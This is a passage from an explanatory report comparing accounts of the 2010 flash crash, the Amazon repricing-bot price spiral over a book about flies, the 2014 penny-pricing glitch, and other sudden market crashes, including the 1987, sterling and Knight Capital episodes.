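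Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that speed explains why prices fell further than their formula predicts. The formula has no term for speed, and the orders used to estimate it were mostly spread over several days. They estimate that the sale on 6 May was about 15 times as fast as earlier sales of similar size. If the temporary part of the price drop grows in proportion to speed, as in another of their models, the predicted drop rises from 0.61 per cent to about 9 per cent, which is more than enough to explain the actual fall.

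It is too much, in fact, and the calculation is rough in other ways. The factor of 15 comes from two earlier sales, and the 0.61 per cent assumes all 75,000 contracts, though the program had sold fewer than half of them when the price reached its low. The sale could plausibly have caused the whole fall or a small part of it, depending on how one allows for speed, and Kyle and Obizhaeva themselves call this part of their discussion speculative. (Albert Kyle also worked on the account-level study, so the two are not independent.)

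Their model does help explain how prices could rise after the low even though, according to the official reconstruction, the program was then selling faster. In the model, traders take very rapid selling as a sign that terrible news is coming, and the price collapses. When the news does not arrive, the price recovers even though the selling continues. The account records fit this reasonably well. According to the 2011 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues, fundamental sellers sold just over 80,000 contracts net in the 13 minutes of the fall and more than 110,000 in the 23 minutes after the low. Fundamental buyers bought just as many after the low. Per minute, the selling had slowed by only about a fifth since the fall, while the buying had risen by about a quarter.

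### Did arbitrage fail first?

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, look for the cause in the links between markets. Arbitrage normally lets a seller of E-minis also reach buyers of SPY and of the shares in the index. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can reach only E-mini buyers, and the price has to fall much further to attract enough of them.

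Yueshen's INSEAD Knowledge article *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* reports that the same shares began trading at different prices on different exchanges just before the crash. The shares where this happened first were the first to crash. Yueshen suggests that these price gaps might give investors three to ten minutes' warning.

At the widest gap, a trader could buy E-mini futures for over 1 per cent less than the price bid for the SPY fund. On a contract worth about 53,000 dollars, that was an apparent profit of more than 500 dollars, compared with 12.50 dollars for a single tick, the smallest price move. Either the arbitrageurs had left or they doubted that both halves of the trade would execute and not be cancelled later.

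Menkveld and Yueshen also had trading data from Waddell & Reed. The firm sold most of its contracts in the minutes after the breakdown, when the E-mini was recovering more slowly than SPY. They estimate that selling then cost the firm between 98.6 and 229.8 million dollars, or very roughly 2 to 6 per cent of the value of the sale. If they are right, the firm many blame for the crash was also among those it hurt most.

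They call their evidence for the breakdown in arbitrage "suggestive", which seems fair. Price gaps between markets could cause a crash, but they could also be an early symptom of one, since thin order books make prices jump at different moments in different places. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the opportunistic traders' purchases during the fall and the arbitrage trades that firms described to CFTC and SEC staff. Arbitrage must have worked for much of the decline. It may have failed only towards the end, or mainly between the share exchanges. In either case, its failure would help to explain how deep the fall was, but not how it began.

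### One-sided trading in the hours before

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) looked for signs of trouble earlier in the day. They measured order-flow toxicity, their term for the risk that market makers are trading with people who know more than they do. Market makers cannot identify these people, but when nearly all orders are buys or nearly all are sells, some of the traders placing them probably have information the market makers lack.

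One measure of trading imbalance divides trading into blocks of equal volume and estimates how much of each block came from people keen to buy and how much from people keen to sell. A block of 100 contracts that splits 55 to 45 has an imbalance of 10 per cent, and one that splits 80 to 20 has an imbalance of 60 per cent. The measure is the average imbalance over recent blocks. Kirilenko and colleagues report that it reached abnormal levels in the hours before the crash.

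On this view, market makers were already losing money and cutting back well before 2:32 p.m., so the sell program hit a market that was close to collapse. The E-mini's order book had been thinning since the morning, which is consistent with this. But one-sided selling is also to be expected on a day of bad news about Greece. It can explain why the market was fragile but not why it broke at 2:42 rather than an hour earlier. A warning signal is also useful only if it doesn't go off on most days without a crash.

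### The order messages

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, reconstructed the E-mini's order book from the exchange's messages, to the millisecond and to ten price levels on each side. They combined this with order messages for SPY from the Nasdaq exchange. These messages, which the account-level study lacked, include orders that never traded but do not identify the accounts.

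One study compared 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, the day of the heaviest message traffic the exchange had recorded. Traffic on the two days was not dramatically different, and apart from the crash, prices followed a similar path between 2:15 and 3:15 p.m. Heavy message traffic therefore does not seem to be enough to bring a market down.

Their conclusion supports the official one. They think unsettled conditions, the size of the Waddell & Reed sale and the way the program carried it out are together enough to explain the crash, and they back this up with a simulation. They are cautious about this conclusion because they, like the staffs, did not have the specifications of the programs that were trading.

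They also found, for the first time, that reports of SPY trades were reaching the public record of prices later and later, starting at about the same time as the crash. Anyone relying on this feed was seeing old prices mixed with new ones. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labeled as late, as the rules required, and the recovery started immediately afterwards.

The firms responsible for reporting trades may have been unable to keep up, in which case the delay was a symptom of the crash. Alternatively, traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices, and returned once they could use the labels to identify which ones to ignore. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin had not decided between these explanations and described their observations as preliminary and tenuous. The second explanation fits the distrust of data that firms described to the CFTC and SEC staffs,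 although the staffs doubted that delays were the main factor. If the labels did help to end the crash, the five-second pause in the E-mini deserves less credit than it usually gets, although it may have given the reporting firms time to catch up.

### Objections from Nanex and the exchange operator

Nanex, a company that sells market data and comments on markets, disputes a basic part of the official account. It argues that the large seller only posted offers and waited for buyers, and never sent orders that would trade at once. If so, all the sell orders that used up resting buy orders must have come from other traders.

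Menkveld and Yueshen found in the seller's own data that half of its orders were market orders and half were limit orders, which name a minimum price. Kirilenko and colleagues cite this finding against Nanex, and it refutes the claim that the seller never took a bid. But Nanex may be partly right, because some of the limit orders may have waited for buyers. In that case, the program took bids for only some of the 35,000 contracts it sold on the way down.

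According to Encyclopedia.pub, CME, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, said its investigation had found no evidence that high-frequency trading played a role in the crash in its index futures, and that automated trading had helped to keep the market stable. CME earns fees from trading, so it was not a neutral party, but the account records support part of its case. The high-frequency traders were too small to have caused the selling and did not detectably change their behaviour as prices fell. The market makers held the contracts they had bought early in the crash until after the pause.

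The claim that high-frequency traders played no role in the crash is hard to defend. They sold their roughly 2,000 contracts when few bids were left, and the price fell sharply as they sold. Kirilenko and colleagues argued in the 2011 draft that these traders could neither have caused nor prevented the fall without dramatically changing their strategies. Even if that is right, their selling may have deepened the fall.

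### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

In 2015, US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a self-employed futures trader in London, had contributed to the crash. The Department of Justice charged him with wire fraud, commodities fraud, price manipulation and spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. The CFTC also brought a civil case against him.

The authorities said that Navinder Sarao kept large sell orders in the E-mini book slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they would not be filled. To other traders and their programs, it looked as if a lot of selling was about to come, and they might lower their prices in response. The CFTC alleged that he did this for more than two hours before the crash on 6 May, with orders worth close to 200 million dollars, and that this contributed to the conditions behind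 the crash.

In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. His plea establishes that he used fake orders to deceive other traders, but not that those orders caused the crash, since neither offence requires proof of that. The spoofing count cannot cover 6 May 2010, because Congress did not outlaw spoofing by name until July 2010.

Some evidence suggests that his orders mattered. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin confirm that the E-mini's order book became much heavier on the sell side in the hour before the crash, but only at prices some distance from the market, where his orders would have been. Analyses by the government's experts, including the finance professor Terrence Hendershott, suggested that large imbalances between buy and sell orders at those prices significantly affect later prices.

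Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin tested the same relationship on various days and found little or none. The statistically significant effects they did find were minuscule over the relevant period. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash, and say that even if it would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

The size of Sarao's orders also counts against the government's theory. They were worth 200 million dollars, about 5 per cent of the value of the Waddell & Reed sale, and orders that never trade do not use up bids. The charges covered several years of trading, and the market did not crash on the other days. But fake orders can do harm without trading. If some programs withdrew because of what they read deeper in the order book, his orders could have helped to empty the buy side. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin accept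 that nobody can rule this out after the event.

### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

None of the researchers think high-frequency traders started the crash. They broadly agree that the E-mini was already fragile when the sell program began, and that the selling far exceeded what the usual intermediaries would hold. Even Menkveld and Yueshen, who emphasize other factors, treat the large sale as part of what happened.

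Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin consider a big, badly executed sale in a nervous market enough to explain the crash, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the market collapsed because arbitrage failed. Both can be right only if the sale caused arbitrage to fail, for example by moving prices so fast that arbitrageurs stopped trading. If arbitrage failed for some other reason, such as a technical fault between exchanges, the sale was not sufficient, and without that failure it might have caused a fall closer to the 0.61 per cent that Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula gives.

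The dispute over Sarao is a more direct contradiction. The government's experts concluded that imbalances deep in the order book noticeably move prices in this market, while Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded that they do not. The experts' view seems less likely, mainly because it implies that a single trader of modest size could regularly move prices in one of the most active markets in the world. But the government's side had evidence about which orders were Sarao's, while Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin could only test the effect of deep orders in general.

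Why the crash ended is also disputed. The five-second pause, the labels on late trade reports and the return of buyers at low prices came close together, so their effects are hard to separate using records from a single afternoon.

Trading records don't show whose bids disappeared in the last minute before the low. Finding that out would require a record of every order, including cancelled ones, with the account that placed it. Such data exist, since Kirilenko and colleagues mention a 2014 study by Adam Clark-Joseph that applied their categories to order messages. But the CFTC had by then closed its records to academics.

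## Price spirals between repricing bots

In 2011, a biologist worked out the rules of two booksellers' repricing bots on Amazon by repeatedly reloading a web page. The case was much smaller than the flash crash of 6 May 2010, and outsiders still cannot read the rules of most of the programs that traded that day.

### The book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. According to *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011), Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones. A seller called profnath offered one new copy for $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 for shipping. A seller called bordeebook offered the other for $2,198,177.95, according to Wired's *How A Book About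 Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011).

Eisen first suspected a joke, but both sellers had thousands of customer ratings. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices were close to $2.8 million and less than $5,000 apart. By that evening the more expensive copy cost $3,536,675.57. He kept watching and found that once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Several hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

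Eisen could only guess at the reasons for the two formulas, but he thought profnath probably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. Bordeebook's rule is stranger, since a seller who is always more expensive would seem to get no sales. Eisen preferred the explanation that bordeebook did not own the book. If someone ordered it, bordeebook would buy profnath's copy and send it on, so it needed a price well above profnath's to make a profit. Bordeebook also had many more ratings than profnath, and some buyers might pay extra for a well-known seller, but Eisen doubted that many would.

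In *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (2011), the rare-book dealer Dan Gregory gives another reason for pricing above a rival. He writes that an inexperienced seller who sees a book at 50 dollars may ask 55 to suggest a better copy or a better class of bookseller. He says some sellers rely on this and have programs do it for them. Either motive would produce the same prices, and neither seller seems to have publicly explained its pricing.

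The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's copy cost $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed at $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. But bordeebook's formula was evidently still running, and prices began to climb again. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book at $237.19 on 23 April. The old formulas would have taken bordeebook's price to about $217 after two rounds and $275 after three, so one of the sellers had probably changed its rule or set a price by hand. According to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*, by the following Tuesday profnath had dropped out, bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, and a larger bookseller was offering one in better condition for $197.67.

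### Why the price ran away

Call profnath's multiplier *a* and bordeebook's *b*. If bordeebook's price is P, profnath's next price is aP, and bordeebook's next price is b times that, or abP. Each full round therefore multiplies the price by ab:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The price rises by nearly 27 per cent a round. After *n* rounds it is P × (ab)ⁿ, where P is the starting price and a and b are the two multipliers, so ten rounds multiply it by about 10.78. The first prices in the table were observed, and the rest are calculated from the multipliers.

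| Round | profnath's price ($) | bordeebook's price ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,730,046 | 2,198,178 |
| 1 | 2,194,441 | 2,788,233 |
| 2 | 2,783,493 | 3,536,675 |
| 5 | 5,680,526 | 7,217,614 |
| 10 | 18,651,741 | 23,698,697 |

The calculated price after the second round is within a dollar of the price Eisen saw on the second evening. After the tenth round it is $41 above the actual peak, a difference that rounding in the published multipliers can explain. At one round a day, ten rounds before 18 April is 8 April. That date is consistent with Eisen's blog post of 22 April, which described something his laboratory had noticed "a few weeks ago".

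Nobody recorded the price at which the spiral started. If bordeebook's price had been 100 dollars and both programs had followed the same daily routine, it would have taken about six weeks to reach the price that Eisen's colleague found. If the spiral had continued for another sixteen days after the peak, the price would have passed a billion dollars.

When two sellers each set their price as a multiple of the other's, the outcome depends on the product of the two multipliers. If it is above 1, prices grow without limit. If it is below 1, they shrink towards zero, and if it is exactly 1, they stay constant. Since profnath priced only 0.17 per cent below its rival, any markup above about 0.17 per cent by bordeebook would have made prices run away, though more slowly if the markup was smaller than the actual 27 per cent. For prices to fall despite that 27 per cent markup, profnath would have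 had to undercut by more than 21 per cent.

Downward spirals are common in the book trade, according to Gregory. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1 per cent, the price halves in about 35 rounds, which can take a week or two if their programs reprice several times a day. Gregory says many used books end up at a penny, with the seller making a small profit on the shipping charge.

Some formulas don't use a multiplier. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, cites a Financial Times report that sellers could set a price one dollar below their rivals'. With such rules, the starting price can determine whether prices rise or fall. Suppose one seller asks a dollar less than bordeebook, and bordeebook keeps its 27 per cent markup. If bordeebook starts at 10 dollars, the rival asks 9 and bordeebook moves up to 11.44. If it starts at 4 dollars,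 the rival asks 3 and bordeebook moves down to 3.81. Prices rise if bordeebook starts above about 4.70 dollars and fall if it starts below.

A product of exactly 1 can still cause harm because it keeps a price wherever an outside event has put it. MediaPost, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on accounts from former Amazon employees, gives the example of a sale at Target, a large US retailer. Amazon matched the sale price and other retailers matched Amazon. When Target's sale ended, the others stayed at the low price because they were still matching one another. Amazon told Fortune (2023) that it had built a pricing program called Project Nessie to stop its price matching from making prices unsustainably low, and had since scrapped it. The Federal Trade Commission, which sued Amazon over competition, alleges that Amazon used Nessie to push prices up, so Amazon had an interest in giving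 a harmless explanation. But price matching could plausibly keep prices low in this way, whatever Nessie was for.

Neither bookseller could have spotted the problem by reading its own formula. Profnath's rule could only set a price below another seller's. Bordeebook's rule, facing a rival who set prices by hand, would have raised the price once, to 27 per cent above the rival's, and stopped. Prices spiralled because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1, and the site showed each seller the other's price but not the other's multiplier. This differs from cases where programs learn by trial and error to keep prices high, because neither formula had to change. Either seller could have found the problem by looking at its own listing, but apparently neither did for at least ten days.

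A ceiling in either formula would have stopped the spiral. If bordeebook's program had capped its price at 500 dollars, that price would have stayed there and profnath's would have stayed at 499.15. If only profnath's program had had that cap, profnath's price would have stopped at 500 and bordeebook's at about 635. A ceiling works even if the seller doesn't know the other's rule or that there is a loop. Hern thinks competent users of the tool would have set such a limit and arranged for a person to be notified when the price reached it. Choosing a limit also takes little judgement, since any figure between a hundred dollars and a few thousand would have worked for this book.

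Using a price from outside the loop would also have stopped the spiral. The same page listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, which both programs apparently ignored. If profnath's program had undercut the cheapest copy of any kind, it would have listed its copy at $35.48, bordeebook's would have been listed at $45.08, and both prices would have stayed there until another seller changed a price.

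### What Eisen could establish from the prices

Eisen had no access to the sellers or to Amazon's records, but he had a series of prices with nine or ten digits each, and two sellers are very unlikely to hit the same ratio to six decimal places by chance. The ten-round calculation is only a partial further check, because the multipliers come from the same prices, but it shows that both formulas held for the whole run and that nobody interfered. The mechanism is therefore better established than almost anything about the 2010 crash.

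The prices do not show why either seller chose its formula, which software it used, or when the loop began. They also can't confirm Eisen's assumption that neither program had a check on absurd prices, since a $50 million ceiling would have produced the same record. A hoax is possible in principle, though it would have been an odd use of two well-rated accounts. Later retellings don't help, because they rely on Eisen's post and sometimes get it wrong. Wired, for example, attributes bordeebook's $3.54 million price to profnath.

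This is about as clear a case of joint harm as one could expect, judged by the three questions that separate joint harms from those caused by a faulty part. Each program apparently did what its owner had told it to do, neither could have reached a million dollars against a person setting prices by hand, and a price limit in either would have prevented the spiral.

It is less clear that the spiral did much harm. Nobody is known to have paid $23.7 million, or to have bought either new copy while the price was climbing. Readers could buy a used copy for $35.54. At most the sellers missed a sale, and if Eisen's guess is right, one of them had no book to sell.

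### The penny prices of December 2014

A later failure cost sellers money. RepricerExpress, a company in Derry, Northern Ireland, supplied software that adjusted Amazon sellers' prices to keep them competitive. Between 7 and 8 p.m. on 12 December 2014, in the busiest shopping season of the year, the software cut many of its users' prices on Amazon's UK site to as little as one penny.

Shoppers bought quickly. Go2Games, a video games retailer, told Channel 4 News that it had shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59 (*Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch*, 2014). Another seller claimed to have lost £100,000 of stock within two hours and expected to be bankrupt in January (EcommerceBytes, *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*). Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* reported that about 2,000 sellers and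 up to 75 million items were involved. The estimate of 75 million came from Feedvisor, which sold a competing product.

The total loss is uncertain. The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* put it at potentially hundreds of thousands of pounds. Individual sellers' claims of losses come from people who wanted compensation, and Amazon said it had cancelled the vast majority of the orders. The worst losses fell on sellers who let Amazon store and ship their stock, because some of those parcels left before anyone could stop them. Amazon referred these sellers to the software company. City A.M.'s *Amazon glitch sparks outrage as thousands of products sold for 1p* reported that some of them joined together to hire a lawyer. Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* reported that some Go2Games customers returned their purchases after an appeal, but that the firm still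 had no clear prospect of compensation on 17 December.

Fortune (2014) reported, without giving a source, that the software had "generated a self-reinforcing loop" that repriced goods down to a penny. If so, sellers' prices were interacting as in the book spiral, but pushing each other down instead of up. RepricerExpress had not announced a cause by the Sunday.

Most of the evidence points to a fault in one product, RepricerExpress. The company told its customers that evening that the problem was "an issue with our software", and its chief executive, Brendan Doherty, said it had sent incorrect prices to Amazon. The trouble started at about the same time for sellers of unrelated goods, and the company stopped sending wrong prices to Amazon within about an hour of the first reports. Feedvisor said its customers were not affected.

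The speed of the price fall also makes an ordinary undercutting loop less likely. Two sellers undercutting each other by a penny at a time would need 1,999 cuts to bring a 20-pound item down to one penny, or about 33 a minute for an hour. With cuts of 1 per cent, they would need about 760. The bots in the book case repriced once a day, and the ones Gregory describes did so several times a day or hourly. A loop could have lowered prices this fast only with very frequent or very large cuts, and software that made those would already have been faulty. On the available evidence this was not a joint harm, although a full account from RepricerExpress could change that.

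A floor price in the software would have helped only if the faulty part of the program applied it. A limit enforced by Amazon is safer because it applies to any price the software sends. The week before the fault, Amazon UK had told sellers that from 14 January 2015 they could no longer opt out of all its checks for pricing errors. They would have to set a minimum and a maximum price for each product, or Amazon would apply its own default rules and take down listings that looked wrong. Amazon had reason to worry before December, because a similar fault at a repricing service in 2012 had reportedly affected 100 sellers.

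### Later cases and how common the bots are

Eisen thought it impossible that his laboratory had happened to find the only upward spiral. That seems reasonable, since it takes little to start one. But no upward spiral documented as closely as his seems to have come to light between 2020 and 2026. This may be because buyers ignore a price that is far too high, so nobody loses money or complains. When a price is far too low, buyers can clear out the seller's stock before the seller notices.

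An absurd price alone does not prove that there was a spiral. In 2020, cabinets priced at up to 14,500 dollars on the furniture site Wayfair set off a conspiracy theory about child trafficking. Wayfair said the industrial cabinets were correctly priced. Morris (2020), in *What causes crazy-high prices on Wayfair and Amazon?*, gives other ordinary explanations. Some sellers raise the price of an out-of-stock item to an outrageous level because that is quicker than taking down the listing, and others post a very high price to make their other products look cheap. Asking the seller may not settle the question. The New Daily emailed booksellers about an absurdly priced paperback for *Amazon’s curious case of the $2600 used paperback* (2018), but they did not reply. Eisen's case is persuasive because he had a sequence of prices, whereas most people who come across an absurd price take only one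 screenshot.

Trade accounts suggest that repricing bots are common, but they do not give the share of sellers who use them. In 2011 Gregory called the programs "widely used" and thought that nobody could sell hundreds of cheap books a day without one. He said that small sellers with a few hundred titles were using them too, and that Amazon had urged his own firm to adopt one because competitors had them. He prices by hand, and says that he is describing the market from observation, not experience. The RepricerExpress failure in 2014 apparently affected about 2,000 of that supplier's customers, which gives a rough minimum for the number of users.

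SellerLogic's *Amazon Price Glitch* claims that nobody uses rule-based repricing any more, and that the last incident that seriously harmed sellers was more than ten years ago. SellerLogic sells repricing software, so it has a reason to describe the problem as solved. There is some evidence against this on Amazon's seller forums, where Seller_0KUBbLWjYxgEf's thread *Amazon price bug my fba items selling for 70% cheaper* drew 183 replies. The thread is undated, but one seller in it mentions that RepricerExpress had become Repricer.com, so it is later than the 2014 failure.

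Sellers in the thread said that Amazon's data feed had started to include a false delivery charge, often £4.49, on goods that Amazon delivers free. Their programs aimed at a total price including delivery, so they cut the price of the goods by the same amount. Users of at least two companies' software reported this. In a related thread, *Possible Pricing Error*, Seller_12pMeBWoPHK1S reported that an item had dropped from £9.99 to £1.26 with no pricing software running, then traced the drop to a button on Amazon's site for matching the leading offer. Another seller there, who used a third program, BQool, said that items worth £6 had sold for 67p more than 300 times.

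These are sellers' accounts, and Amazon does not confirm them in the threads. If they are right, the main fault was one bad number that many programs received at once. The programs did not have to react to one another for prices to fall together, just as share-trading firms in 2010 could withdraw together because the same price fall had taken them all past their limits. But a single deduction of £4.49 from £6 leaves £1.51, not 67p. Rival sellers' bots may have taken off the remaining 84p by undercutting one another's mistaken prices.

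## Other sudden crashes compared

The crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-documented case of trading programs producing extreme prices together, but one crash is not enough to tell which of its features were essential. Other markets have crashed suddenly, before and since. In some cases many traders were selling by similar rules, while in others one firm made a mistake. Researchers have also searched trading records for much smaller crashes, which are far more common.

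### Crashes with many sellers

US share prices fell by 32 per cent within days in October 1987, and by about 20 per cent on 19 October alone. The main suspected cause was portfolio insurance, a rule under which pension funds and other institutions sold shares as prices fell to limit their losses. In one simple version, an investor with 100 million dollars who cannot afford to lose more than 10 million keeps five times that margin, or 50 million, in shares. If shares fall by 10 per cent, the investor loses 5 million and has a margin of 5 million left, so the rule allows 25 million in shares. The investor still holds 45 million and has to sell 20 million. This is prudent for one investor, but when many follow the rule, their sales lower the price and they all have to sell again.

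Kyle and Obizhaeva put the portfolio insurers' sales at about two-thirds of an average day's trading. Leland and Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, argued that this was far too little to cause the crash. On 19 October the sales came to only 0.2 per cent of the value of US shares, and they doubted that selling one share in 500 could bring the market down by a fifth. They had an obvious interest in that answer, but other financial economists agreed with them. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, which allows for how fast large markets trade, predicts a fall of about 17 per cent. That is still only about half of the actual fall, and they suggest that breakdowns in the trading system may have added to it. A presidential commission had documented these breakdowns. (Kyle was on its staff.)

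Prices took about two years to recover from the crash of 19 October 1987, so it was not a flash crash. An episode three days later was more like one. Index futures fell by about 20 per cent at the opening, on large sell orders that the press attributed to the investor George Soros, and recovered within minutes. The orders came to only about 2 per cent of a day's trading.

On 15 October 2014, US government bonds had a flash crash in reverse, with prices shooting up and then falling back. Staff from five US agencies wrote the main account, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). A bond's yield falls when its price rises, and the yield on the ten-year note fell from 2.02 to 1.86 per cent in about six minutes from 9:33 a.m. Five minutes later it was back at 1.99 per cent. The price moved only about 1.4 per cent, but this is one of the steadiest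 markets in the world. The yield's range over the whole day was 0.37 percentage points. Only three days since 1998 had seen a wider range, all with major policy announcements. The only notable news on 15 October was a weak report on retail sales an hour earlier, which would normally have lowered the yield by about 0.02 percentage points.

The staff found no single cause, although they had records that identified the participants. Principal trading firms, which trade their own money, mostly through fast automated programs, did about 70 per cent of the trading in the ten-year note as its price rose. Their combined position barely changed, because some of their programs were buying aggressively while others were selling to whoever wanted to buy. Most of the aggressive buying added to positions that the programs already held, rather than offsetting recent sales as market makers' buying sometimes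 does.

Before and during those minutes, resting orders thinned out as they had in 2010, to about a fifth of their usual amount. Bank dealers posted wider prices and for a while offered hardly any bonds for sale. The trading firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered smaller quantities. Even so, trades took place at every price on the way up and down, and the trading platforms did not have to cancel any trades. The staff also noticed a surge in order cancellations, which slowed the futures exchange just before 9:33, and an unusual number of trades in which one firm was both buyer and seller. They could not tell whether either was related to the price move.

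Sterling fell faster and much further on 7 October 2016. At 00:07 London time, the pound dropped from 1.26 dollars to 1.1491 on one of the main trading platforms in under 40 seconds, a fall of almost 9 per cent. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) reports that most of the fall reversed within ten minutes. By 00:20 the pound had settled 2.2 per cent below its starting level.

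The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, published the official account, *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016*, in 2017. In the first eight seconds of the crash, traders on one currency platform exchanged about 252 million pounds for dollars, nearly all of it through aggressive sales of sterling, yet the price fell by less than 1 per cent. The serious trouble started when the pound reached about 1.24 dollars. The futures exchange paused trading for ten seconds, the gap between buying and selling prices on the currency platforms widened sharply, and within another 19 seconds several platforms had no resting orders to buy pounds.

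According to BIS, two kinds of automatic selling probably made the fall worse. Banks that had sold options on sterling had to protect themselves by selling more of the currency the further it fell, much as portfolio insurers had sold shares in 1987. Customers' stop-loss orders added a smaller amount of selling. Data from the 12 most active banks suggest that both together could have required sales of up to 3.5 billion pounds. In the ten minutes around the crash, only a little over 2 billion pounds changed hands on the two platforms BIS studied, so many of those sales cannot have happened there. But the potential selling levelled off at around the price where the pound stopped falling, which fits the idea that this selling was driving the fall.

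Many market-making programs widened their prices and then stopped quoting for two to 30 minutes. Many of the firms running them told BIS they were content to have stayed out, even though they could have bought pounds very cheaply. BIS warns that if firms respond to such events by making their programs quicker to withdraw, each firm will be safer but the market may not be.

Nobody knows what started sterling's fall. A Financial Times article about the French president's demands for tough Brexit negotiations appeared ten seconds after the fall began, and its news was hours old. BIS could not rule out a typing error or market abuse, but had almost no hard data for either. More than a year later, *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), still gave no precise cause, though the FCA's data showed that banks and other dealers had made the fall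 worse by withdrawing from the market. Noss, Pedace and colleagues (2017), in *The October 2016 sterling flash episode*, found that the later part of the fall was larger than the observed sell orders would explain. They think this might support BIS's suggestion that the pause in futures trading worsened the fall, since some market makers' programs used futures prices to set their own.

The time of day mattered too. BIS estimated from the preceding four days that a given increase in price swings widened the gap between buying and selling prices nearly seven times as much around midnight as during the rest of the day. The estimate is rough, but several other sudden currency moves also happened in quiet hours. The South African rand lost about 8 per cent in ten minutes in January 2016, and the New Zealand dollar lost about 10 per cent against the yen in two minutes on 24 August 2015, during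 a steep fall in US shares. But the Treasury episode happened at one of the busiest times of the day, so sudden moves can happen outside quiet hours. Some also have a clear cause. In January 2015 the Swiss franc rose by about 41 per cent in 20 minutes because the Swiss central bank had stopped holding it down, then lost over 60 per cent of that gain in the next 20.

In cryptocurrency markets, the exchange can make the forced sales. Traders often borrow most of the money behind a position and put up a deposit. When losses have used up most of the deposit, the exchange's liquidation program closes the position at whatever price it can get. Someone who puts up 10,000 dollars to hold 100,000 dollars' worth of bitcoin would lose the whole deposit after a 10 per cent fall, so the program sells before the price gets that far. The sale lowers the price and may trigger the forced sale of another borrower's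 position. On 22 June 2017, a single multimillion-dollar sale on the exchange GDAX lowered the price of ether, another cryptocurrency, from about 318 dollars to 224. The drop set off about 800 stop-loss orders and forced sales, and the price briefly reached ten cents.

On 10 October 2025 a similar cascade ran through many exchanges at once, after President Trump announced a further 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin dropped from about 122,000 dollars to about 105,000 and regained roughly half of the loss by the end of the day, while many smaller coins fell much further. The data company CoinGlass counted more than 19 billion dollars of forcibly closed positions in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. Arbitrage links prices across exchanges, so a forced sale on one could push borrowers on others over their limits.

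The evidence for this case is the weakest of the four. The totals come from what exchanges chose to publish, and no regulator seems to have reconstructed the day from account records. Some of the damage may have come from how particular exchanges valued deposits. Binance, the largest exchange, compensated users after the price of some coins they had used as deposits fell far lower there than elsewhere. It is therefore unclear how much of the fall came from liquidation programs reacting to each other and how much from the tariff news or faulty valuations.

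### When one firm's mistake does most of the work

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. On that server, the change set off an old piece of code that kept sending orders without recording that the customers' orders had already been filled. According to the SEC, which fined the firm 12 million dollars the following year, the server turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight did more than half of the trading. Knight lost over 460 million dollars and needed a rescue within days.

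Other firms' programs were on the other side of most of Knight's trades, but the harm did not depend on how they reacted. Knight would have bought and sold the same unwanted shares even if everyone else had been trading by hand.

Citigroup's mistake on 2 May 2022 is harder to classify. A trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth 58 million dollars but typed the figure into the wrong field, which created an order for 444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it and let 189 billion through to an execution algorithm, which sold about 1.4 billion dollars' worth of European shares before the trader cancelled the order. Sweden's main share index fell by 6.8 per cent in about five minutes, and Denmark's by almost as much. Both quickly recovered most of the loss. UK regulators fined Citigroup 61.6 million pounds in 2024.

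The mistake clearly came first. But $1.4 billion is not a huge amount to sell across all of Europe, and there were fewer buyers than usual because it was a public holiday in Britain. Other programs may also have withdrawn their bids or sold. As in 2010, a large automated sale hit a thin market, though this sale was unintended.

The table applies the three questions for telling joint harms from faults in one program. The answers are judgements, and "not known" means the published evidence does not settle the point.

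| Episode | Did each program do what its maker specified? | Would any one of them, alone in ordinary conditions, have done the harm? | Would changing a single one have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, October 1987 | Apparently yes | Probably not | Probably not, as many funds used the rule |
| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | Not known | Probably not, as no large order stands out | Not known |
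| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Apparently yes, though a typing error is possible | Not known | Not known |
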